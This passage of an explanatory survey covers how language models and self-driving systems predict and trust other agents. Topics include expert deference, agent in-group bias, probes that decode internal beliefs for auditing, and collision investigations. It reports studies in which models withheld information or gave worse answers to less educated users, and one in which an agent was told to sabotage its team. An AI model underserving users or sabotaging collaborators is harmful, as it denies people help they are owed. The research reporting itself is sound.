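Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. The same calculation gave 98% and 93%, and the remaining preference for algorithms was no longer statistically clear. Stated trust changed direction, with all six models rating the algorithm higher more often than the expert, although the average ratings were close. An audit from 2024 would therefore have been wrong about these models, in the size of one bias and the direction of the other.

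*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found that language models gave far more weight to human experts than to other language models. The study tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on yes-or-no questions. Each prompt stated that up to nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer, which was right half the time. The table shows how often the four models gave the wrong answer when told that nine others had given it.

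| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

These figures include questions that the tested systems would have got wrong anyway, which is one reason the moral judgement figures are so high. Friends had about the same influence as language models, so the systems gave extra weight to expertise, not to people in general. When an expert and a language model disagreed, the systems rarely changed their original answer, but when they did, they sided with the expert in 81% to 95% of cases. When a friend and a language model disagreed, most changes were to the language model's answer.

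It is less clear that this is a bias, because experts usually do know more and nothing in the prompt revealed that these "experts" were right only half the time. The urn formula gives a rough estimate of how much Llama 3.3 70B trusted each group. On a yes-or-no question, a report from a source with reliability q multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), as it would if one urn were all red and the other all blue. On the reading questions, nine wrong answers from experts multiplied Llama's odds in favour of that answer by about 2,900. If Llama treated the nine answers as independent, this corresponds to a reliability of 71% for each expert, compared with 60% for other language models and 56% for friends. None of these is an absurd guess about strangers, even though the answers were uninformative.

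### Why the results point in different directions

These studies can't be combined into a single measure of how AI systems regard people, because they compare different things. "Human" meant an expert in two of them, a friend in one and an unspecified participant in another. Bajaj and Tiganj found a large difference between experts and friends within one experiment. Bo and colleagues found that stated trust also depends on the machine's label in the prompt. An "expert algorithm" got a higher rating than an "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" got a lower one.

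The task matters as well. When asked for a general rating, the system may rely on common opinions about machines because it has no other information, whereas a bet after ten predictions also tests whether it can interpret a record. In the two conformity experiments, the system is confident in its own answers to many questions, which limits the influence of any label, and the product descriptions had no label.

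The result can also depend on whether the system stands to lose anything by its decision. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had them share out points between other participants. The agents favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of AI agents, but not when the prompt described the other group as human. However, the agents couldn't keep any of the points themselves, so they lost nothing by favouring their own group.

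Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, had models divide points between their own group and another. When the points were free, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own group 9.6 points more out of 10 than the other group, based on the label alone. When Terra could keep the points for itself, the difference fell to 2.3. The difference grew by 7.8 points after Terra had a history of ten rounds of play with both groups. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the points almost evenly in both versions of the task.

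Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When the agents' own group had treated both sides equally, favouritism fell to almost nothing. When their group had favoured the other side, all 15 OpenAI models tested also favoured the other side. The agents may therefore be imitating their group's behaviour rather than showing loyalty to it. When one member of the group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own side. Two experiments that use the same labels can reach opposite results if their prompts contain different histories.

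Hiding only some of the labels can also give misleading results. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) reports a study of a system in which three language models score political statements, see each other's scores and then revise their own. Removing the models' names from the shared scores made almost no difference, but the name of another model, which checked facts, still appeared earlier in the process. Removing every name revealed that the effects of the two sets of names had been cancelling out. When the names were visible, models in single-model teams moved more towards each other's scores, and those in a mixed team of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 moved less. The study covers only 30 statements, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

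A system may respond to signs of who is speaking even when the speaker isn't named. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) varied which language model wrote misleading arguments but did not label the arguments with the model's name. More capable models misled Qwen2.5 more often. On several tasks, a larger Qwen2.5 was more misleading than GPT-4o, perhaps because its arguments resembled what the listening system would have written.

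### When a team knows who the expert is

A system may also give too little weight to a description that is true and useful. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four AI agents exercises that psychologists use with people. In one, the team has crashed on the moon and must rank 15 items by survival value. One agent received NASA's reasoning about every item. Each team used Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or a mixture of the two, and its agents talked for four rounds before voting on a ranking.

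The researchers measured the error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct rank. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the error of the expert working alone.

| Exercise | Team didn't know who the expert was | Team knew |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the moon | 79% | 82% |
| Survival at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Choosing a student president | 99% | 74% |

Telling the team who the expert was made little difference in the survival exercises. It may have helped in the election, but the uncertainty is large. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human teams did perform as well as their expert once they knew who it was.

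The conversations suggest why the AI teams didn't. In one, the others wanted to move a heating unit up the list, but the expert refused because the crash was on the sunlit side of the moon and spacesuits control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more tended to do worse in the moon and election exercises, and teams that deferred more tended to do better.

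This resembles dismissiveness, but the experiment can't show whether the agents underestimated the expert or judged the expert correctly and still sought agreement. The latter would be a belief-action gap. Asking each agent privately how likely the expert was to be right about the heater's placement would help distinguish the two explanations.

Teams can also do better than their best member. Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams, drawn from a list that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of exam questions. When the prompt named the most expert agent for each question, the team beat its best single member on four of the five sets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the team scored 36% and its best member 29%.

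The paper's headline figure, a shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1%, compares teams that didn't know who the expert was with an ideal team that gives the right answer whenever any member has it. On Humanity's Last Exam, this ideal team would score 47.5%. Some of that score is luck, because a weak member may guess correctly when stronger ones are wrong. Even the best member was wrong about 70% of the time on this exam, so a team had good reason not to accept an agent's answer merely because the prompt described it as the most expert.

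Compromise also protects a team from a bad member. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the survival exercises, the rankings hardly got worse, because the other agents diluted its influence too. But a team that always averages its members' answers makes poor use of a good member. To do better on both counts, agents have to estimate each other's reliability and weight their answers accordingly.

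### Users with less education

The person being judged may be the user. A system that underestimates what the user can understand might give a simpler answer than they need, or none. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same questions with different descriptions of the person asking. All the models they tested gave somewhat worse answers to users with less education or weaker English. The drop was largest for users with both, and a user's country mattered much less if the user was well educated. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

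The questions had the same right answers whoever asked them, so the descriptions caused the drop in quality. How they did so is less certain. Claude may have predicted that less educated users would misunderstand or misuse an answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that training on human ratings rewards less accurate answers to such users. A language model might also imitate the kind of conversation it associates with a particular user, much as it exaggerates the differences between supporters of two political parties.

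Only the first of these explanations involves a wrong prediction about the user's abilities, and other evidence doesn't clearly support it. GPT-4.1 greatly overestimated how often chemistry students would get the next step right. But a system could overestimate students and still withhold an answer from someone described as having little schooling. To test whether wrong predictions explain the withheld answers, researchers would have to ask the system how likely each user is to understand a full answer, give real users that answer, and test what they understood.

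The urn experiment gives a little evidence about status, because some reporters were professors and others were elementary-school pupils. Luna at high effort declined the Black male professor 27% of the time and, in a separate set of sessions, Black pupils 55% of the time. The rate was 10% for the white professor and 20% for white pupils. These descriptions change age along with education, and some extra doubt about a child's report may be reasonable outside the game. But an answer of 0.5 goes well beyond that, because it treats a child who has just looked at a chip as no better than a coin toss at naming its colour.

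## Beliefs read from inside the network

The evidence so far comes from what AI systems state about other agents and from what they do. This evidence can't always explain a failure. For example, it doesn't show whether the AI team that overruled its moon-survival expert had underestimated the expert. When researchers can run a language model on their own computers, they can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a prompt.

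### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recover a known fact from a network's activations. For example, researchers could use one to test whether a language model represents how often its opponent plays move A.

1. They have the language model play thousands of games, each against an opponent whose rate of playing A they have set at random.
2. In each game, they record the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the language model chooses its move. In GPT OSS 20B, this gives 2,880 numbers per layer.
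3. They train the probe to predict the opponent's rate from these numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts only these weights and leaves the language model unchanged.
4. They test the probe on new games.

If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain information about the opponent that a weighted sum can extract. In this research, an "internal belief" means only that the information can be extracted this way, and the language model may not use it.

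A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who could use the middle-layer activations of small language models such as Llama-3-8B to tell whether a statement was true.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, applied the method to stories. In one, a colleague swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk while she is busy. They trained a separate probe on each of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could identify which milk was in the pitcher. Probes on most heads were no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

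### Decoded and stated beliefs in three kinds of game

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared decoded beliefs with stated ones in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT OSS 20B. The language models played three kinds of game:

- In repeated two-move games, the opponent plays A or B at a fixed rate that the language model doesn't know.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each get one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
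- In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one of them know which word is the secret one. Each gives a one-word clue, then they vote on who the uninformed player, the chameleon, is.

The researchers tried to decode the opponent's rate, the Nash equilibrium of a two-move game, an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. They also asked the language models about each one directly. Decoded beliefs were more accurate than stated ones for everything except the secret word, and some stated beliefs were barely better than always giving the most common answer.

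The exception may come from the method. For the secret word, the researchers measured how closely the activations lined up with the network's own representation of each candidate word, which is a cruder test than training a probe.

The comparison also favours the probes because, in the two-move games, a probe was trained on 2,600 games with the right answers supplied, while the language model had to answer without such training and without reasoning first. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost all the tests.

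Decoded beliefs became less accurate when the inference took more steps. In one test, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, such as one that plays A 28% of the time and one that plays it 63%. Probes identified the type in over 75% of games for the larger language models. When each type had different rates in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the language model had to derive the rates, some results were close to chance. Sobotka and colleagues use the term "observation-belief gap" for this kind of failure, in which a system has the evidence but doesn't form an accurate belief from it.

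The decoded beliefs also followed Bayes' rule less closely as a game went on. With the two types above, each A should multiply the odds of the 63% type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15. The correlation between the actual changes in belief and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's changes were about the right size at first but too small later, so it gave the opponent's later moves too little weight.

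Part of this drift may come from the probe. After many rounds the correct probability is often close to 0% or 100%, and a linear probe may flatten differences at those extremes. But stated beliefs drifted too, though more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were also easier to decode from Llama's activations than the moves in between. The researchers warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and the end and cheating in the middle. However, ease of decoding doesn't show how much each move affects the forecast. A more direct test would be to shuffle the same moves and see whether the decoded rate changes. It shouldn't, because the order of moves is irrelevant to estimating a fixed rate.

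### Does the probe work out the answer itself?

The prompt lists every past move, so the activations may contain that list too. A probe could then count the moves and produce an accurate "belief" that the language model never formed. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw record of the two-move games, including past moves and payoffs, without a language model.

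This control predicted the opponent's rate almost as well as the probe trained on Llama's activations. That makes sense, because the best estimate of a fixed rate is close to the share of past moves that were A. So an accurate probe is weak evidence that Llama had estimated the rate.

For the equilibrium and the opponent's type, the control did no better than chance, while the probe on Llama's activations did clearly better. A weighted sum of the raw numbers can't produce these answers. Take a two-move game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and let the first player's payoffs be *a* if both play A, *b* if only the first does, *c* if only the second does and *d* if both play B. If the equilibrium requires the first player to mix its moves, it plays A with probability

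**(d − c) / (a − b − c + d)**

A linear probe can't do this division, so Llama's network must have done some of the computation. A stricter control would run the same records through an untrained network with random weights, because even random processing can make a record easier to decode with a linear probe.

### Does the information affect the action?

A network may also contain accurate information that has little effect on what the system does. In 1,000 two-move games with random payoffs, Sobotka and colleagues compared each language model's play with the best reply to its decoded belief about the opponent's rate. The best reply would have earned more in about 95% of games.

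That figure includes tiny gains, because a player that plays the worse move with even 2% probability earns slightly less than one that never plays it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, while best replies to its decoded beliefs would have achieved about 97.5%.

But the control could recover the opponent's rate from the raw record. The result therefore shows that Llama made poor use of the evidence in its prompt, but not that it formed a good belief and ignored it. The stated beliefs are clearer evidence of a gap between belief and action, because the language models also earned less than they would have by playing the best reply to the rates they stated.

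Some of Llama's loss was unrelated to its opponent and came from favouring the letter A. When A was the best reply, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was the best reply, Llama gave it a much lower probability that varied widely. Listing B first didn't change this. Newer systems lose less. Playing the best reply to its own stated belief would have helped GPT-5.4 mini in only 8.5% of two-move games, but in 28.1% of three-move games.

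Researchers can test whether decoded information influences actions by altering it. In steering, they shift the activations along the direction the probe found, for example so that the network represents an opponent who plays A more often. They then check whether the language model's choices move towards those it makes when the opponent really does play A more often. This happened in about 70% of trials in the two-move games, where chance would give 50%. In poker, GPT OSS 20B stayed at about 50%.

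The language models may choose poor moves despite good beliefs, or the probe may find only part of what determines the move. Sobotka and colleagues argue that both count as a belief-action gap, since in either case the system fails to use easily available information. That is reasonable when measuring how much payoff a system wastes. But under either explanation, an auditor can't predict what a system will do from a decoded belief alone.

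Adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt changed the language models' moves considerably but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. But in hide-and-seek, the version of Qwen2.5-7B that Xie and colleagues trained to forecast its opponent's moves did better when the prompt described the opponent.

Steering has had larger effects on answers about stories than on play in games. Zhu and colleagues used it to raise Mistral-7B's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. With DeepSeek LLM 7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of scenarios in which it answered both the true-belief and false-belief questions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%, so steering mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Steering may work less well in games because a player has to combine a belief with payoffs, while answering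 a story question only requires identifying the belief.

### The same gap without another agent

A belief-action gap can occur even when a model has no other agent to predict. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied GPT OSS 20B's beliefs about its own position, a key and a door as it moved through a small grid. The model had to collect the key and open the door to reach a goal. In three cases, it walked into a wall but correctly reported that the wall blocked the direction it had chosen.

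The researchers inferred from the system's choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much less valuable each action was than the best action under the decoded belief. This gap averaged 0.467 when the system had to act immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. However, the probe identified the exact cell only 13.1% of the time after reasoning, compared with 34.8% before.

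The vaguer beliefs may explain part of the improvement. If a probe spreads its probability over many cells, all four actions look similar on average, so none can appear to lose much value. A broader measure, which also counts the value lost by not knowing the position, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The inferred values are also uncertain. In new positions, they predicted 29% of immediate actions and 45% of actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing.

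In this study, stated beliefs were sometimes more accurate than the ones probes decoded, so a probe isn't automatically a better guide to what a system knows than a direct question. Across 15 positions, GPT OSS 20B always answered correctly when asked whether a neighbouring cell was blocked, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

Editing the written reasoning also changed the system's preferred action more often than editing its activations. The researchers added one sentence to the reasoning that endorsed the system's second-favourite action. This switched the preferred action every time if the system had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was at least 95%. Steering the activations towards a chosen action worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding random numbers of the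 same overall size to them.

### How a belief changes during reasoning

Since the reasoning text can change the action, it is useful to know what a system believes at each point in the text. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied this in 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more in any one round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played against five simple programs. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence, asked which kind of opponent it faced and what it would do, and read the probabilities of the possible answers. This method measures stated beliefs, but it shows when they form during the reasoning.

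The belief usually settled before the action did. Against a program that always defects, the belief typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning, and the action only near the end.

Reasoning made DeepSeek play worse against tit for tat, a program that copies the other player's last move. The best response is to cooperate, but DeepSeek's average probability of cooperating fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after it. In 94.6% of the rounds in which DeepSeek reached the wrong conclusion about which opponent it faced, it had identified the right one earlier in the same reasoning.

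As mutual defections accumulated, DeepSeek increasingly mistook a tit-for-tat program for one that always defects. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten mutual defections the two programs look identical. A player who suspected that its own defections were causing the other's could test this by cooperating once. But expressions of doubt became rarer as the games went on, whether or not the belief was right.

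The researchers also used a method that lists the words an intermediate layer is making more likely. In one round against tit for tat, "exploit" appeared in these lists 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before DeepSeek wrote it. In about 74% of all rounds, words from this family appeared in the lists but never in the text. The method records 20 candidates at every token, so a word has many chances to appear. Its presence alone is therefore weak evidence that it influenced the decision.

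### The machinery behind false-belief answers

A language model might answer the question about Sally's marble with machinery specific to beliefs, or with something more general. In November 2026, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for this machinery in Qwen2.5-14B by comparing three kinds of question:

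- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where will Alice go to find it?
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- A Python program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each case, something keeps an old value after the world has changed. Each question also has a matched version in which nothing is out of date, because Alice sees the move, the photographer arrives later, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it.

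For each of the 1,920 attention heads, the researchers inserted the head's output from one version into the other and measured how far the answer shifted. One group of heads, mainly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date. Another group, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer.

Mostly the same heads did this in all three tasks. The effects of individual heads in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph stories and at 0.90 with those in the Python programs. Steering the first group with a signal from the photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs 111% as much as steering with a signal from the belief stories. A signal from the Python programs shifted them 75% as much. Transfer to the other two tasks was weaker, between 23% and 68%, so the tasks share mechanisms but don't use them identically. A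 more limited analysis of Gemma 2 27B found a similar division between the two groups of heads.

Sahin and colleagues connect the retrieval step to a mechanism described in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In this mechanism, the network places matching markers beside a stored piece of information and at the point where it will need that information. Later attention heads match the two markers to retrieve the information. The signal that something is out of date may determine whether this lookup returns the old or the current value.

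A high score on false-belief stories may therefore show that a language model is good at handling outdated records of any kind. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. A general mechanism for outdated records is enough to predict where Alice will go. It might not be enough in harder cases, such as predicting what Alice thinks Bob believes, where the system has to track whose record is out of date. The experiment used only three story templates with a single change in each, and it doesn't rule out an additional mechanism specific to beliefs.

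### Finding the source of a bad prediction

If a buying agent states a poor estimate of a supplier's walkaway price, the estimate may be wrong because the agent misread the supplier or because it reported its information badly. With a probe, an auditor can start to separate these explanations:

| Decoded information | Stated belief | Action | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Fits the decoded information | Reporting |
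| Accurate | Accurate | Fits neither | Belief-action gap |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Fits the stated belief | Inference from the evidence |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Fits the stated belief | The probe missed something |

A better question or time to reason might be enough to fix a reporting fault, while an inference fault means the system's beliefs about the supplier are wrong.

Probes are much less useful for measuring overconfidence. Suppose a network represents a 90% chance of a walk-out in cases where suppliers actually leave 70% of the time. A probe trained on what the suppliers did will learn to output 70% in those cases, so its forecasts will be calibrated and won't reveal the network's overconfidence. To measure the system's own confidence, the auditor still needs the system's stated probabilities or a record of the risks it takes.

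Training a probe also requires the true answers. A programmed opponent provides them, but a real supplier rarely reveals its lowest price, and a probe trained with programmed opponents may not work when the opponent is a person.

Outside auditors often can't use probes, because companies that offer their language models only over the internet generally don't give access to activations. Sobotka and colleagues could therefore test GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on their stated beliefs and moves. With such a system, an auditor can reword the question or allow more reasoning. If the stated belief is still poor, the auditor can't tell whether the network contained a better one.

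## Road collisions traced to wrong predictions of people

Self-driving cars continually predict where pedestrians and other drivers will go, and developers can record those predictions. After a serious collision, investigators may therefore be able to look up what the software predicted a person would do, without training a probe.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the software's records and published a timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

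The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. When the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's previous positions. It treated any object it classed as "other" as stationary.

The software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and Herzberg wasn't. It could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

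| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
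| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the radar first detected her. Whenever the software kept the same classification of her for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane. When the classification changed, the prediction usually went back to "stationary". At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, but she was walking from left to right and was about to enter that space.

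The software did not consider that a person might cross outside a crosswalk, just as the Bayesian buyer never considered a 60% walk-out rate. It also kept discarding the evidence that could have revealed the mistake. Uber had good reason to include this possibility, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters.

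### Faults in braking and supervision

The wrong prediction used up most of the available time, but other faults also contributed to Herzberg's death. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent manoeuvres, and the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits. For that situation, Uber had designed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as possible to soften the impact. The car was going 39 mph just before it hit her.

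Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was looking down towards her phone from about six seconds before impact until the last second. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber's design also depended on the prediction that an operator would stay alert while the software drove. Only months earlier, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one.

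Uber changed all these parts of the system. The new software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften a collision, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and put two people in each car.

Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. But several things had changed at once, so the simulation can't show how much the better predictions contributed. The published result also doesn't show whether the software would still have predicted the crossing if it had misclassified her again.

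### Two collisions with buses

In February 2016, a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, hit the side of a bus in Mountain View, California. This appeared to be the first accident that one of the company's self-driving cars had caused (Pritchard, 2016, *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*). According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the car had moved to the right to prepare for a turn and found sandbags in its way. It let some vehicles pass, then moved back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph. It had detected the bus approaching from behind at 15 mph but predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead.

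The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to yield, which makes it harder to call the car's prediction unreasonable. Suppose buses yield 80% of the time in this situation. A car that forecasts 80% is perfectly calibrated, but if it always pulls out, it will be in the way of a bus one time in five. The fault would then be in the decision to pull out. Google didn't publish a probability for the car's prediction, so one collision can't show whether the forecast or the decision was at fault.

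After testing thousands of variations in a simulator, Google's engineers changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles would yield less often than other vehicles.

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The bus had a front and a rear section joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software detected both sections as the bus pulled out in front of it, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

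Unlike the software in the Tempe collision, which had discarded useful history, Cruise's software relied too much on a prediction about the half of the bus it could no longer detect, even though the visible half was slowing. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles within two days and concluded that the problem wouldn't recur, but didn't describe the software change.

### Recent recalls and investigations

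Zoox blamed overconfidence for a collision between one of its empty robotaxis and a car in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns situations in which another vehicle creeps out of a driveway and then stops. Zoox attributed the defect to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would continue into the robotaxi's lane. A robotaxi that planned its path around that prediction might not be able to respond in time when the vehicle stopped.

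Zoox found that this happened only above 40 mph, and had updated all 270 affected vehicles by April 17. It didn't say whether the wrong predictions themselves occurred only at high speed, or whether slower vehicles had enough time to correct them. It also gave no probabilities, so outsiders can't check how overconfident the software was.

Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that this could happen when the software determined that the car might be blocking the bus, a judgement about what the bus driver needed. Waymo reported no collisions.

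Waymo's correction may not have been enough. On November 6, 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the new software. Closer attention to Waymo's cars may partly explain this, but a company's announcement that it has fixed a prediction isn't enough to show that the fix worked.

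In other recent cases, it is unclear whether wrong predictions were at fault. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers cars that moved into an adjacent lane without leaving enough room for other vehicles. Avride attributed this to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". That could mean the software mispredicted the other drivers, or predicted them correctly but planned badly. Most of Avride's changes restricted the manoeuvres, which could reduce collisions even if the predictions stayed the same.

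In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran across a road in Santa Monica from between stopped vehicles, causing minor injuries. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), doesn't give a cause, so it isn't clear whether the car wrongly predicted the child's movements, as in the Tempe collision. The car may have been unable to see the child in time to respond.

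### Why collisions don't give an error rate

Investigations start with failures, so they can show how a prediction went wrong but not how often such predictions go wrong. Suppose a fleet has ten collisions after predicting that a bus would yield. Those collisions followed 1% of the predictions if the fleet made 1,000 of them, but only 0.001% if it made a million.

Neither figure is the error rate of the predictions. Many buses may have failed to yield without a collision, because the car stopped in time or the bus driver swerved. Some errors also rarely cause collisions. For example, a car that wrongly predicts that every pedestrian will step into the road will mostly drive slowly. Collision records therefore overrepresent errors in the dangerous direction, and their average signed error is a poor measure of the system's bias in ordinary driving.

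Larger collections of crashes also lack the uneventful trips needed to calculate an error rate. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes in which an automated system had been driving within the previous 30 seconds. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) cautions that a similar analysis provides only descriptive statistics and makes no claims about safety.

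### A robot that trusts its predictions less after a surprise

Uber responded to the Tempe crash partly by adding the missing possibility, but engineers can't list everything a person might do. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed a more general remedy in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their robot checks whether a person is behaving as its model predicts, and makes its forecasts less certain if the person isn't.

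The method starts with a common formula for predicting people who usually, but not always, choose the action that best serves their goal:

**probability of an action = exp(β × value of that action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all possible actions**

The value measures how well an action serves the goal the robot assumes the person has. The formula predicts that the person will almost certainly choose the best action if β is large, and that every action is equally likely if β is zero. Researchers usually call β the person's "rationality", but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. Someone who walks around a spill, for example, may look irrational only because the robot hasn't detected the spill.

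For example, a robot assumes that a pedestrian wants to continue along the pavement. At each step, the pedestrian can continue (value 0) or cross the road (value −1). A "rational" model with β = 5 gives crossing a probability of e⁻⁵ / (1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.7%. A "no idea" model with β = 0 gives it 50%. The robot initially assigns a probability of 95% to the "rational" model and 5% to the "no idea" model, so its overall forecast of a crossing is about 3%.

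Then the pedestrian makes a crossing move, and the robot applies Bayes' rule:

1. The "rational" model had a prior of 0.95 and gave the move a probability of 0.007. Multiplying them gives 0.0067.
2. The "no idea" model had a prior of 0.05 and gave the move a probability of 0.5, which gives 0.025.
3. The "no idea" model's new probability is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0067), or about 80%.
4. The forecast that the next move will also be a crossing is about 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0.7%, or 40%.

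A robot with only the "rational" model would still forecast 0.7%. With both models, a single surprising move makes the robot much more careful, even without being told why the pedestrian might cross. If the pedestrian then returns to the pavement and makes six ordinary moves, the robot's weight on the "no idea" model falls back to about 6%.

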